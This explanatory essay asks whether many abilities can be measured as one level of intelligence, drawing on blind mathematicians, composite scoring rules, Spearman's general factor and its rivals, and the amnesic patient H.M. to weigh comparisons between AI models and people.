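# Can many abilities be measured as one level of intelligence? Uneven human abilities and the comparison of AI with people

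## What treating many abilities as one quantity would require

Intelligence tests, examination averages and league tables of artificial intelligence (AI) models all turn many results into one number. A psychologist gives a child a series of short tests and reports an IQ. An AI company tries a new model on thousands of questions and announces that it scored higher than the previous one. People also treat capability as a single quantity, like height, when they call one colleague brighter than another or ask whether AI has reached human intelligence. Psychologists have argued for more than a century over whether capability is a single quantity, and AI researchers now face the same question. People whose abilities are very uneven are a good place to begin, because for them it matters a great deal how the results are combined.

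Bernard Morin, a geometer born in Shanghai in 1931, was completely blind by the age of six. In 1967 he exhibited a way of turning a sphere inside out. *What is it like to be a blind mathematician?* (2011) explains that the surface may pass through itself but must not be punctured, ripped, creased or pinched. Stephen Smale had proved in the late 1950s that this was possible, but his argument seemed too complicated to turn into an actual procedure. Building on ideas he shared with two colleagues, Morin worked out the intermediate shapes and modelled them in clay, by touch, so that sighted mathematicians could draw them. Yet in *The World of Blind Mathematicians* (*Notices of the American Mathematical Society*, 2002), he said that he was "never good at computing" and that blindness had made this worse. He could, however, grasp a whole shape at once, inside and outside together. He thought disability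 makes both a person's gifts and their deficits more pronounced.

A single figure for Morin's intelligence would have to combine very uneven abilities. He could not do any task that needs sight, and he was weak at long calculations for a mathematician, but few people could picture surfaces as well as he could. Hardly anyone would rate his geometry lower because he was blind.

### The argument from disability

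That reaction contains an argument, which runs as follows.

1. Some people lack one ability wholly or almost wholly, and have others at an ordinary or exceptional level.
2. We do not rank the intelligence of such people by what they lack.
3. So a missing ability does not by itself fix a person's level of intelligence.
4. We should hold machines to the standard we apply to people.
5. So a missing ability does not by itself fix a machine's level of intelligence either.

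Turing (1950) came close to this when he proposed judging a machine by typed conversation. He did not want to penalise a machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane, and typed conversation tests neither beauty nor speed. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) offer a recent version in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*. They maintain that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, already have general intelligence. In response to critics who object that these models have no bodies, they cite the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. According to Johnson's University of California account of the comment, they conclude that intelligence does not require motor abilities.

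Philosophers quickly objected in the discussion below Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. Will Conner pointed out that Hawking was an embodied human being with aims of his own. People who think intelligence needs a body usually mean that it needs feedback from an environment and the capacity to adapt to it, and Hawking had both. Daniel Story objected that Chen and colleagues shift their definition. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then set aside motor control, which is arguably one of those tasks. Conner's point about Hawking seems right. Hawking remained a first-rate physicist after losing nearly all voluntary movement, but he grew up with a working body, so his case doesn't show that a mind could develop without one.

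Even if every premise held, the argument would only answer the objection that a system is not intelligent because it cannot do some particular task. It would give no evidence that the system's remaining abilities amount to intelligence. Chen and colleagues themselves say that a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and can do nothing else, lacks general intelligence. The claim that a system is intelligent therefore needs separate evidence, and Marcus disputes the evidence Chen and colleagues offer in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. He argues that good results on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models, do not entail general intelligence.

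The premise that we do not rank people by what they lack is often false as a description of behaviour. Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate Artificial Intelligence Effectively, We Need to Confront Ableism* describes how listeners take a stutter as a sign of half-formed thought. CASTAC, an anthropology blog, criticises a "deficit model" that measures everyone against an imagined normal person and records only the shortfall. The premise must therefore mean that we *ought* not to rank people this way, for either of two reasons. The moral reason is that people deserve equal respect whatever they can do. The evidential reason is that a man's blindness tells us little about how well he reasons. Only the evidential reason applies straightforwardly to machines, and its strength depends on which ability is missing.

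### Profiles, weights and rules

An *ability*, or *capability*, is what a person or system can do on a class of tasks under stated conditions. An *ability profile* is the list of someone's scores, one for each ability. A *composite score* is one number computed from a profile by a stated rule, most commonly a weighted average.

Suppose A scores 90 on one ability and 20 on another, while B scores 60 on both. If the first ability has a weight *w* between 0 and 1, and the second has a weight of 1 − *w*, A's composite score is 90*w* + 20(1 − *w*), or 20 + 70*w*. B's is 60 whatever the weights. A therefore ranks above B only if *w* is greater than 4/7, or about 57%. C, who scores 95 and 70, ranks above both whatever the weights, because C scores higher than A and B on each ability.

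| Weight on the first ability | A (90, 20) | B (60, 60) | C (95, 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41 | 60 | 77.5 |
| 0.5 | 55 | 60 | 82.5 |
| 4/7 | 60 | 60 | 84.3 |
| 0.8 | 76 | 60 | 90 |

A and B change places as the weights change, but C stays on top in every row because it *dominates* both of them. One profile dominates another when it is at least as good on every ability and better on at least one. When that happens, nobody needs to defend a choice of weights, but every ability added to the list is another chance for dominance to fail. Morin did not dominate Lawrence Baggett, a fellow blind mathematician who did a great deal of calculation in his head and said that he had never been very good at geometry. As far as one can tell, Baggett did not dominate Morin either.

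A weighted average is a *compensatory rule*, which means that strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another. Under a *non-compensatory rule* it cannot. If the composite is simply the lowest score in the profile, A gets 20 and B gets 60, and a higher score on the first ability would not raise A's composite. Similarly, a pass mark of 50 on each ability would fail A however well it did on the first. Some rules fall in between, such as the geometric mean, which for two equally weighted abilities is the square root of the product of the scores. It gives A about 42. If the weights are unequal, A needs about 73% of the weight on the first ability to overtake B, compared with 57% under the weighted average. A score of zero on any ability that carries weight makes the geometric mean zero.

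If sight is on the list of abilities, the lowest-score rule gives Morin an intelligence of zero, which is absurd. A weighted average avoids this result because his skill in geometry can offset his blindness. The argument from disability therefore counts against applying a non-compensatory rule to the wrong list of abilities, but it doesn't rule out composite scores in general. Non-compensatory rules are also appropriate in some cases. For example, an airline needs pilots who can land, however well they take off.

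Leaving an ability off the list gives it no weight. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) explicitly excludes motor skills and touch, so as to measure the mind rather than its "actuators or sensors". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across a broad range of cognitive tasks.) This is a reasonable way to avoid counting Hawking's paralysis against his intelligence. But Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, show why the boundary between the mind and its sensors is hard to draw. Picking out objects in a cluttered room takes very complex processing, well beyond what the eye does, so leaving out vision would also leave out a large part of most people's thinking.

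Comparing a machine with "a human" also requires choosing which human. Suppose a machine scores 80 on the first ability and 65 on the second. It dominates B, but it beats A only if the first ability has less than 9/11 of the weight. Whether it is "above human level" therefore depends on which person it is compared with. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) makes this complaint more generally, arguing that people differ by upbringing, schooling and access to tools, and that there is no agreed way to aggregate their abilities.

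### Four claims that people run together

The claim that intelligence comes in levels may be about ranking, prediction, causes or sizes, and each kind of claim needs different evidence.

The claim about ranking is that everyone has a place in one order, from less intelligent to more. Some such order is easy to produce. For example, adding each person's chess rating to their shoe size gives one, with ties. The more serious claim is that one order is better justified than the others, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel deny. They argue that for any model that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, another model that is about as plausible will give a very different figure. Formal results on ranking bear on how far their denial can be taken.

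Using a composite score for prediction requires a separate claim, that a person's results on tests they have taken indicate how well they will do on tasks they have not yet tried. This is an empirical claim about a population. It has considerable support among people, because those who score above average on one mental test tend to do so on others, but it may not hold for other populations. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the puzzles in IQ tests may correlate with some wider set of capacities in humans, but deny that a language model's score on the same puzzles supports the same inference.

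A stronger claim is that one underlying cause produces the scores. Psychologists can compute a general factor, the single statistical variable that best accounts for the correlations among a set of tests, but summarising correlations with one variable does not show that they have one cause. For example, a pupil's average mark this year predicts next year's marks quite well, even though it depends on diligence, teaching, sleep and money.

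Blindness like Morin's is weak evidence against a general factor of intelligence. A ranking rule can still assign him a number, and a correlation describes a tendency across many people, so it allows exceptions. A common cause also remains possible, because glaucoma and torn retinas are local damage, and a single cause could still lie behind everything else he did. His case is much better evidence against inferring a person's whole profile of abilities from one of them.

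The claim about sizes is that differences between scores have a magnitude, so that one can say a system gained twice as much this year as last. Whether that makes sense depends on the scale. On an *ordinal* scale the numbers give only an order, like finishing places in a race: the runner in first place may have beaten the second by a metre or by a minute. On an *interval* scale equal differences stand for equal amounts, as with degrees Celsius, where the step from 10 to 20 is as large as the step from 20 to 30. (It still makes no sense to call 20 degrees twice as hot as 10, because the zero is a convention. "Twice as intelligent" would need a true zero as well.)

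If an AI system scores 100, 110 and 130 in successive years, its annual gain seems to have doubled from 10 to 20. But if the scale is only ordinal, 100, 120 and 130 would represent the same results equally well, and the gain would have halved. Chilson and Schwitzgebel observe that describing intelligence as growing exponentially requires putting intelligences in a linear order. It also requires the sizes of the intervals between scores to be meaningful.

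Averages have the same problem. With equal weights, B leads A by 60 to 55. If the scores on the second ability are only ordinal, we can renumber A's 20 as 50 and leave B at 60, since A still comes below B. A's average is now 70, and A leads. Renumbering that keeps the order within each ability does not change dominance, so C remains ahead of both. Test percentages have this problem too, because they count questions, and the ten questions that raise a score from 80 to 90 may be far harder than the ten that raise it from 20 to 30.

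### Kinds of disability

Different kinds of disability bear on the argument in different ways. A *sensory* disability, such as blindness or deafness, removes or reduces the information a person gets through one of the senses. A *motor* disability restricts movement and often speech. A *specific cognitive* disability affects one mental ability, such as reading or recognizing faces, and leaves others largely intact. A *general intellectual* disability is a broad limitation in reasoning and learning that begins in childhood and affects everyday life.

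For sensory disability, there is evidence beyond famous names, which are a selected sample. No list of eminent blind mathematicians could support the claim in the title of the Institute for Advanced Study's *Why Blind People Are Better At Math*. The review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting* reports that blind children do as well as sighted children, or better, at counting, mental arithmetic and naming the midpoint between two numbers. *Altered grid-like coding in early blind people* compared 19 people blind from birth or early childhood with 19 sighted people. Participants imagined walking between two numbers on a clock face and then said whether a third number lay to their left or right. They also listened to short sums and solved them. The researchers detected no difference in accuracy between the groups, but with so few participants they could easily have missed a small one.

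Blindness can also impair abilities other than sight. *Early visual deprivation disrupts the mental representation of numbers* cites findings that blind people are less ready to adopt a viewpoint other than their own when exploring by touch, and that visually impaired people may judge the distance of a sound less accurately. The review, by contrast, lists relative distance among the things blind people hear better, though the tasks and groups may well differ. In any case, losing a sense changes several abilities in a profile and improves some of them, so one cannot simply remove sight from the profile and leave the rest unchanged.

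Motor disability provides the argument's easiest cases but its weakest evidence, since few people thought that reasoning depended on muscles. Specific cognitive disability is a harder test, because a reasonable person might count the missing ability as intellectual, and the person's other abilities can still be strong. General intellectual disability does not fit the opening premise. When most scores are low together, a composite loses less information, and it would be evasive to say that nothing general has been measured. Even then, a person's abilities can still be uneven. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss so-called savants, people with a cognitive or developmental disability and one extraordinary skill, such as naming the weekday of any date across centuries. They add that people exaggerate when they equate autism with such skills.

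Anyone who applies the argument to a machine therefore has to say which kind of disability its failure resembles. A language model without arms is a little like Hawking, but that comparison would not apply to a model that failed at nearly every unfamiliar problem.

### Lacking an ability and lacking the means to show it

A person can also score low because they had no way to show what they could do. Norberto Salinas, blind since age ten, grew up in Argentina when there was no mathematics in Braille, and his parents read material aloud and recorded it for him. His father had to ask whether his son could sit the entrance examination for the University of Buenos Aires. Salinas got the maximum grade. Later, when an examiner needed a graph, Salinas drew it on the palm of the examiner's hand.

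The practical way to separate a person's ability from the effect of the channel is to give the same problem through a different channel. If the score rises, the first test was measuring the channel, at least in part. Emmanuel Giroux, another blind geometer, explained in *The World of Blind Mathematicians* that long calculations are hard to follow in Braille, because the writer punches holes in the paper and has to turn it over to read them, whereas a geometrical idea is compact enough to keep in mind. So some of what looks like a gift for geometry and a weakness in calculation may come from working in Braille. Morin's own weakness in calculation probably came from both ability and channel, since he thought he had never computed well and that blindness had made the problem worse.

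Machines raise the same problem. Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine a language model's server placed in a desert without power and a self-driving car entered in a chess tournament. They say it would be unfair to infer from either failure that the machine lacks general intelligence. But the two cases differ, because the server would answer questions as before once its power was restored, while the car could not play chess even with the board in full view of its cameras.

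Sometimes a test requires people to show an ability in a particular way. Baggett, who became a professor of mathematics, never learned the standard method of long division because it was too clumsy to carry out in Braille. He worked out his own ways of dividing instead. An examiner who gave marks only for the standard layout would have wrongly recorded that he could not divide.

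## Spearman's schoolchildren and the general factor in human test scores

In *"General Intelligence," Objectively Determined and Measured* (1904), the British psychologist Charles Spearman published early evidence that people who are strong in one ability tend to be strong in others. He measured how closely two rankings agreed by their correlation, which is 1 when the rankings match perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

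### The pupils and the tests

Spearman tested 123 people, most of them children. He interviewed the 24 oldest pupils of a village school in Berkshire one at a time in his house, and measured the smallest differences in pitch, brightness and weight that each could reliably detect. Their teacher ranked the same children for cleverness. Spearman asked the oldest pupil to rank her schoolmates for common sense, then asked the second oldest to do the same. He had the second come in as the first left, so that they could not coordinate their answers.

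The sensory rankings correlated with the intelligence rankings at 0.38 on average. Spearman thought the true figure was much higher, because errors in either ranking weaken the correlation between them. To correct for this, he divided 0.38 by the square root of 0.55 × 0.25, where 0.55 was the average correlation among the intelligence rankings and 0.25 the average among the sensory tests. The result was slightly above 1, the highest possible correlation. He averaged it with similar estimates, got 1.00, and concluded that what the intelligence rankings had in common was exactly what the sensory tests had in common. But 24 children are too few to estimate the 0.25 accurately. If it had been 0.35, the corrected correlation would have been 0.87.

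The printed data also rank two children sixth for cleverness and none sixteenth, a mistake the historian Raymond Fancher pointed out in 1985. *Spearman's School data*, an online re-analysis, corrects the mistake and recalculates the correlations. They differ somewhat from Spearman's, but the sensory and intelligence rankings still correlate at 0.39 on average. Pitch and brightness, however, have almost no correlation with each other (−0.02).

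Spearman's better-known table comes from a preparatory school that trained boys for Harrow. Thirty-three boys listened to 48 pairs of tones and wrote down which tone in each pair was higher. Spearman took their places in classics, French, mathematics and English (which covered all lessons taught in English, such as history and geography) from the school's examinations. He also obtained a ranking of their musical ability. To correct for age, he compared each boy's place in school with his place by age. A boy who was 20th in the examinations and 22nd by age ranked above one who was 15th in the examinations and 16th by age. Practice greatly improves the ability to tell tones apart, so the table covers only the 22 boys who were taking music lessons.

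| | Classics | French | English | Mathematics | Pitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.83 | | | | |
| English | 0.78 | 0.67 | | | |
| Mathematics | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.64 | | |
| Pitch | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.45 | |
| Music | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.40 |

Every correlation is positive, even between mathematics and telling two notes apart. Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold. But Spearman noted that the best musician in the school was far from the top intellectually.

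### How one factor reproduces four school subjects

Spearman thought each score had two parts: a general factor, *g*, which affects every test, and a specific part, which affects only one. If we put all scores on a common scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a boy's score in classics is

classics = λ_C × *g* + specific part

where λ_C, the *loading*, is the correlation between classics and the general factor. If the specific parts are unrelated to *g* and to one another, two subjects can correlate only through *g*, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. For classics and French, r_CF = λ_C × λ_F.

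Nobody observes *g*, but the loadings follow from the correlations. Multiply the correlation of classics with French by that of classics with English, and divide by that of French with English. The loadings of French and English cancel, which leaves the square of the loading for classics:

λ_C² = (r_CF × r_CE) / r_FE = (0.83 × 0.78) / 0.67 = 0.97

The other two pairs of subjects give 0.87 and 0.85. The average of the three is about 0.90, and its square root is the loading for classics, 0.946. The same steps give 0.858 for French, 0.813 for English and 0.770 for mathematics. Multiplying each pair of loadings gives six predicted correlations to compare with the ones Spearman observed.

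| Pair | Observed | From one factor |
|---|---|---|
| Classics and French | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Classics and English | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Classics and mathematics | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| French and English | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| French and mathematics | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| English and mathematics | 0.64 | 0.63 |

Four loadings reproduce six correlations to within 0.03. Spearman later relied on a check that doesn't require estimating the loadings. If one factor explains all six correlations, then r_CF × r_EM and r_CE × r_FM must be equal, because each is the product of the same four loadings. Their difference, called a *tetrad difference*, should therefore be zero. Here it is 0.531 − 0.523, or 0.009 when calculated from the unrounded products. The other two are 0.062 and 0.054, a weaker result given that the products are only about 0.5.

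A single factor fits the data well, but 22 boys are too few for a strong test. With a sample that size, a correlation of 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.11, so chance could easily hide a second factor or falsely suggest one.

### What later batteries found

Larger sets of tests soon showed that one factor was not enough to explain the correlations. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly with each other than their loadings on *g* would predict. Spearman had seen a hint of this, because his two Latin papers shared something that his two French papers lacked. In the 1930s the American psychologist Louis Thurstone developed a method for finding several factors at once, and used it to argue for separate primary abilities such as verbal comprehension, number, spatial visualisation and memory.

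Thurstone's method involves a choice that the data cannot settle. Each test can be drawn as an arrow on a sheet of paper, with a narrow angle between tests that correlate strongly. The factors are axes drawn on the same sheet, and turning them doesn't change the angles between the arrows. An analyst can therefore run an axis through the middle of all the arrows and call it *g*, or run an axis through each cluster and find no general factor, and reproduce the same correlations either way.

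Thurstone's separate abilities also correlated with one another. According to *Do Executive Attentional Processes Uniquely or Commonly Explain Psychometric g*, this is why most psychologists now describe intelligence as a hierarchy with *g* at the top. John Carroll set out the best-known version in 1993, after re-analysing several hundred data sets. It has narrow abilities at the bottom, the general factor at the top, and a few broad abilities in between, such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. Psychologists later merged it with the work of Raymond Cattell and John Horn to form the Cattell–Horn–Carroll model, which many modern test batteries draw on.

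In a varied battery, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the differences between people. The calculation above gives 72% for Spearman's four school subjects, but examinations at one school are much more alike than the tests in a modern battery. With a share of 45%, a person's scores can still vary widely from test to test. Even if we knew someone's general factor score exactly, our best prediction of their score on any one test would typically be off by about 11 points on a scale like that of IQ, where the standard deviation is 15 points.

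IQ also predicts outcomes outside the test. *Bridging Brain and Cognition* lists educational and occupational achievement and mortality among the outcomes that *g* predicts. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that about half the variance in test scores is stable from age 11 to about 80. Predictions from IQ work much better for groups than for individuals, since a correlation of 0.3 with an outcome accounts for only 9% of the variance in it. Even so, few other psychological measures predict so many outcomes over so long a period, which is good evidence for using a composite score to make predictions.

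### The same correlations without one cause

Spearman left open whether *g* was one function or several. He wrote that all branches of intellectual activity share "one fundamental function (or group of functions)". This qualification matters because a group of functions can produce the same correlations as a single one.

*A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence* (Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn, 2009) reports that Godfrey Thomson, another British psychologist, had realised this by 1914. He supposed that the mind contains a great many small elements, or *bonds*, and that each test draws on a random selection of them. A bond might be a gene, a piece of knowledge or a habit of thought. Each person has some strong bonds and some weak ones, and the strength of one is unrelated to the strength of another.

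Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, a commentary hostile to the theory, sets out the algebra. Suppose there are N bonds, and two tests draw on fractions p₁ and p₂ of them. On average the tests share p₁ × p₂ × N bonds. Their correlation is the number of shared bonds divided by the geometric mean of the numbers that each test uses:

r = p₁p₂N / √(p₁N × p₂N) = √(p₁p₂)

With 1,000 bonds, a test that uses 640 and a test that uses 360 share about 230 and correlate at 0.48. The formula has the same form as Spearman's product of loadings, with √p in place of λ. If classics used 90% of the bonds, French 74%, English 66% and mathematics 59%, the four subjects would have the same correlations as in the one-factor column above, and the expected tetrad differences would be zero. Bartholomew, Allerhand and Deary (2013), in *Measuring mental capacity*, therefore call the two models statistically indistinguishable,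 although they imply very different things about the brain. Thomson challenged the basic idea of *g* within about ten years of its introduction, although Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in their *Guest Editors' Introduction* to a journal issue on network models, write that it went unchallenged for almost a century.

In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities become correlated because they help one another grow. A larger vocabulary, for instance, makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments is a good way to learn words. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* describes how they adapted an equation that ecologists use for interacting populations. For each ability *i*, with current level xᵢ, the rate of growth is

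dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

where the sum covers all the other abilities. The first term is growth that the ability would achieve alone: it proceeds at a rate set by aᵢ and stops at a limit, Kᵢ. The second term is the help it gets from the others, and Mᵢⱼ is the strength of the help that ability *j* gives to ability *i*. Growth stops when xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ, so each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from the others.

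If two abilities help each other with a strength of 0.2 and each has a limit of 100, both level off at 125. If a child's limit for the first ability is 120 instead, the first levels off at about 146 and the second at about 129, even though the second ability's limit is still 100. When the two limits are equally variable but unrelated across children, the final levels still correlate at 0.38. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models* points out that with many abilities, the links do not have to be strong or connect every pair.

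There is some direct evidence for this theory, which its supporters call mutualism. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development* (Kievit and colleagues, 2017) followed 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart on average. Those who began with better vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who began with better reasoning gained more in vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a *g* model did. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children* (Kievit, Hofman and Nation, 2019) found the same in 227 children aged six to eight. Simulated data sets of similar size showed that the rival models would almost always have fitted better if they had been true. But both studies measured only two abilities and did not try to change either, so something else, such as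 good teaching, could have caused the gains in both.

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) is closer to Thomson's. Its main claim, as summarised in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence*, is that each test item requires several mental processes, but no single process is necessary for every item. Some processes are specific to one kind of material, such as words or shapes. Others, such as keeping information in mind and controlling attention, apply to many kinds. According to *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable*, tests draw on these general processes more often than on the specific ones, whereas Thomson's bonds all had an equal chance of selection.

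Process overlap theory also uses a partly non-compensatory rule. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* explains that strength in one specific process can make up for weakness in another of the same kind, but one general process cannot make up for another. Suppose a puzzle requires someone to remember the instructions and resist an obvious wrong answer, and they have a 50% chance of the first and a 90% chance of the second. If the chances multiply, they solve the puzzle 45% of the time. Perfect resistance to the wrong answer would raise this only to 50%. In this theory, *g* is an index of overall performance, like a stock market index, and has no effect of its own on anyone's score.

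### Replies from those who take g to be a cause

Tredoux replies that Thomson's theory still assumes *g*. Thomson's bonds must be able to help with any test, since otherwise sharing them would produce no correlation, so each bond is a small piece of general ability. The fraction of bonds that a test uses is the same quantity as its squared loading on *g*. Tredoux adds that Thomson never explained how a mind would divide a problem among its bonds or combine the results. The psychologist Arthur Jensen, a leading defender of *g*, also thought the theory was too vague to test.

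The complaint about vagueness is fair, but a pool of shared elements is still different from a single cause. Two people could have the same total strength, and so the same composite score, with completely different strong bonds. If general ability were instead a single quantity, two people with the same amount of it would not differ in general ability. Process overlap theory is also less vague than Thomson's theory, because it names processes that experimenters can study separately.

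Defenders of *g* can also point out that the same factor appears whatever tests one chooses. Spearman compared twelve pairs of groups of measures, and after correction their common elements correlated at 1.00 on average. Genetic evidence also supports a general factor. A single genetic factor accounts for an average of about 58% of the genetic variance in the cognitive traits analysed together, although the share ranges from 9% to 95% across traits. Neither result rules out the alternatives. Any two large groups of tests would draw on much the same bonds. A gene could affect scores on many tests through one property of the brain, through several processes that the tests share, or by improving one ability that then helps the others to grow.

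Changing one ability and then measuring the others would give better evidence than correlations from a single round of testing, which cannot show whether mutualism or *g* explains them, however many people take part. Lessons that improve a child's vocabulary should later improve the child's reasoning if mutualism is right, but not if *g* is the only link between the two.

### Differences between people and the workings of one mind

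Even if *g* were a real cause of the differences between people, it would not follow that each person's mind contains a general ability used on every test. Fast typists tend to make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but any one typist makes more mistakes when typing faster. An analyst who had only compared different typists could not have guessed this. Similarly, one person's list of scores contains no correlation from which to calculate a factor.

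Correlations also don't reflect abilities that everyone has to the same degree. All of Spearman's boys could presumably remember a question long enough to answer it. If they all did this equally well, the ability contributed nothing to the correlations, even though a boy without it would have failed every exam. Neuropsychologists learn about such abilities from people who have lost them, for example through amnesia or aphasia.

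The general factor found in a study also depends on who is in the sample. Spearman left one boy out of his preparatory-school results as "mentally too abnormal", so his table doesn't show how that boy's abilities were related. He also recognised that university students, whom examiners have already selected for ability, show weaker correlations than schoolchildren. For example, if two tests correlate at 0.70 in a whole population because of one normally distributed factor, they correlate at only about 0.46 among people who are above average on that factor.

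### Do abilities separate at higher levels?

In 1927 Spearman suggested that tests correlate more strongly among people of low general ability than among people of high ability. Psychologists call this Spearman's law of diminishing returns. Douglas Detterman and Mark Daniel revived the idea in 1989, when they reported that correlations among mental tests were highest in groups with low IQs. Selection like that in the last example cannot explain this difference by itself, because splitting a normal distribution in the middle narrows the spread of scores equally in both halves.

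*Diminishing returns as a function of the association between within-individual average performance* describes a study of 10,535 Irish schoolchildren. Researchers divided the children by verbal reasoning score, then analysed their results on seven other tests. The single component that best summarised those tests accounted for 43.6% of the variance among the low scorers and 36.2% among the high scorers. Dividing the children by spatial or numerical ability gave gaps in the same direction, of 6.7 and 5.3 percentage points respectively.

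Other results are weaker. Arden and Plomin (2007), in *Scant evidence for Spearman's law of diminishing returns in middle childhood*, tested British twins at ages seven, nine and ten. The main component was stronger in the low-ability group at every age, but most of the differences were not statistically significant. According to *Sources of Artifacts in SLODR Detection*, a meta-analysis confirmed the general tendency, but only a little over half of its individual studies did, and critics objected that it left out studies that used newer methods. *Differentiation in Cognitive Abilities Beyond g* describes one such method, which adds the square of *g* to the model instead of dividing people into groups, and checks whether each further increase in *g* brings a smaller gain in test scores.

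The stronger correlations between tests among low scorers could also come from the conditions of testing. Sorjonen and Melin (2020), in *Diminishing returns as a function of disturbance*, simulated people whose scores suffered to different degrees from illness, low motivation or trouble with the language. Such disturbances lower several scores together, so they put more people into the low-scoring group and strengthen the correlations there. The simulation produced this pattern without any difference in how abilities were organised.

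If the law is right, people with a general intellectual disability should on average have less uneven abilities than people with high IQs, because profiles tend to be flatter when tests correlate more strongly. That is a reason not to treat an uneven profile as typical of disability. But the effect looks small. If all the correlations among the seven Irish tests were equal, they would be about 0.34 for the low scorers and 0.26 for the high scorers. The typical gap between a child's results on two tests, relative to the spread of scores in each group, would then be only about 6% smaller among the low scorers. Most of those children had no intellectual disability, so the figure may differ for people who do. Examiners also need to rule out Sorjonen and Melin's explanation in each case, because a child who does not understand the instructions can get a low, flat profile whatever their abilities.

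## People who lost one ability and kept the rest

Henry Molaison, whom researchers called H.M. until he died in 2008, had minor epileptic seizures from the age of 10 and major ones from 16. By 1953 he could no longer work, despite heavy medication. On 1 September that year the neurosurgeon William Scoville removed tissue from the inner side of both of Molaison's temporal lobes, going back 8 cm from the tips. The tissue included much of the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in each lobe. The seizures became less disabling, but Molaison could no longer recognise the hospital staff or find his way to the bathroom.

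Scoville and Milner (1957), in *Loss of Recent Memory After Bilateral Hippocampal Lesions*, reported H.M.'s results on psychological tests in April 1955. His IQ was 112, up from 104 just before the operation, and they thought he might have improved because he was less drowsy. His memory quotient, a Wechsler Memory Scale score that also averages 100, was only 67. He gave the date as March 1953 and his age as 27, although he was 29. He had talked to a doctor just before entering the room, but denied that anyone had spoken to him.

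Scoville and Milner reported that he still had not learned his new address ten months after his family moved. He did the same jigsaw puzzles day after day without getting any better at them. Half an hour after eating lunch in front of Milner, the psychologist, he could not name anything he had eaten or remember eating at all. Yet his early memories seemed vivid, and a long series of tests found nothing wrong with his perception, abstract thinking or reasoning.

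### What the IQ test did not sample

The Wechsler–Bellevue, the IQ test that H.M. took, consists of short tasks such as answering general-knowledge questions, defining words, doing sums mentally and copying patterns with blocks. People do not have to recall, an hour later, something they learned at the start of the test. H.M. had learned his vocabulary and general knowledge before the operation. The patients with the worst memory loss could also keep a three-figure number in mind for several minutes, longer than most IQ questions take, but they forgot it as soon as their attention moved to something else.

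H.M.'s IQ therefore gave no weight to the ability he had lost. It was also a poor guide to his daily life, because most people with an IQ of 112 can find their way home alone, and he could not. Giving memory half the weight would not have solved the problem. His IQ of 112 and memory score of 67 average about 90, but someone who scored 90 on both tests would, unlike H.M., remember eating lunch.

The memory quotient is a composite score too. Scoville and Milner tested ten patients and obtained both scores for seven of them.

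| Patient | IQ | Memory quotient | Gap | Lasting memory loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.M. | 112 | 67 | 45 | Severe |
| D.C. | 122 | 70 | 52 | Severe |
| M.B. | 78 | 60 | 18 | Severe |
| M.R. | 123 | 81 | 42 | Moderate |
| A.Z. | 96 | 84 | 12 | Moderate |
| E.G. | 93 | 90 | 3 | None |
| I.S. | 122 | 125 | −3 | None |

The gap between the scores is a poor measure of how much a patient had lost. M.R. had a gap of 42 points, but she knew what year it was and that she had had an operation in 1952. M.B. had a gap of 18 points, yet she could not describe any other part of the hospital where she had lived for more than three years. One reason is that patients earn points on the Wechsler Memory Scale for tasks such as counting backwards and repeating digits, which people with severe amnesia can often do. The 1945 version did not score recall after a delay, on which these patients did worst.

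The last two patients in the table help show which damage mattered. E.G. had lost the hippocampus on one side only. I.S. had lost tissue on both sides, but Scoville had stopped before he reached the hippocampus. Most of the others had severe psychiatric illnesses and had been too disturbed for detailed testing before surgery. H.M. is better evidence because his earlier IQ is known.

Two later findings complicate the description of him as a man who lost memory and kept everything else. In 1962 Milner reported that over three days of practice he got better at tracing a star seen in a mirror, so he could still learn a motor skill, although he did not remember doing it before. *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* argues that he also had problems with language, though other researchers tested his grammar and vocabulary and found them normal. The paper also gives his IQ as 116 at the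 age of 44 and 112 at 71 to 72. His IQ was stable for about 40 years after the operation, but a stable IQ would not reveal a mild loss in something the test barely measures.

### Children who learned facts without remembering events

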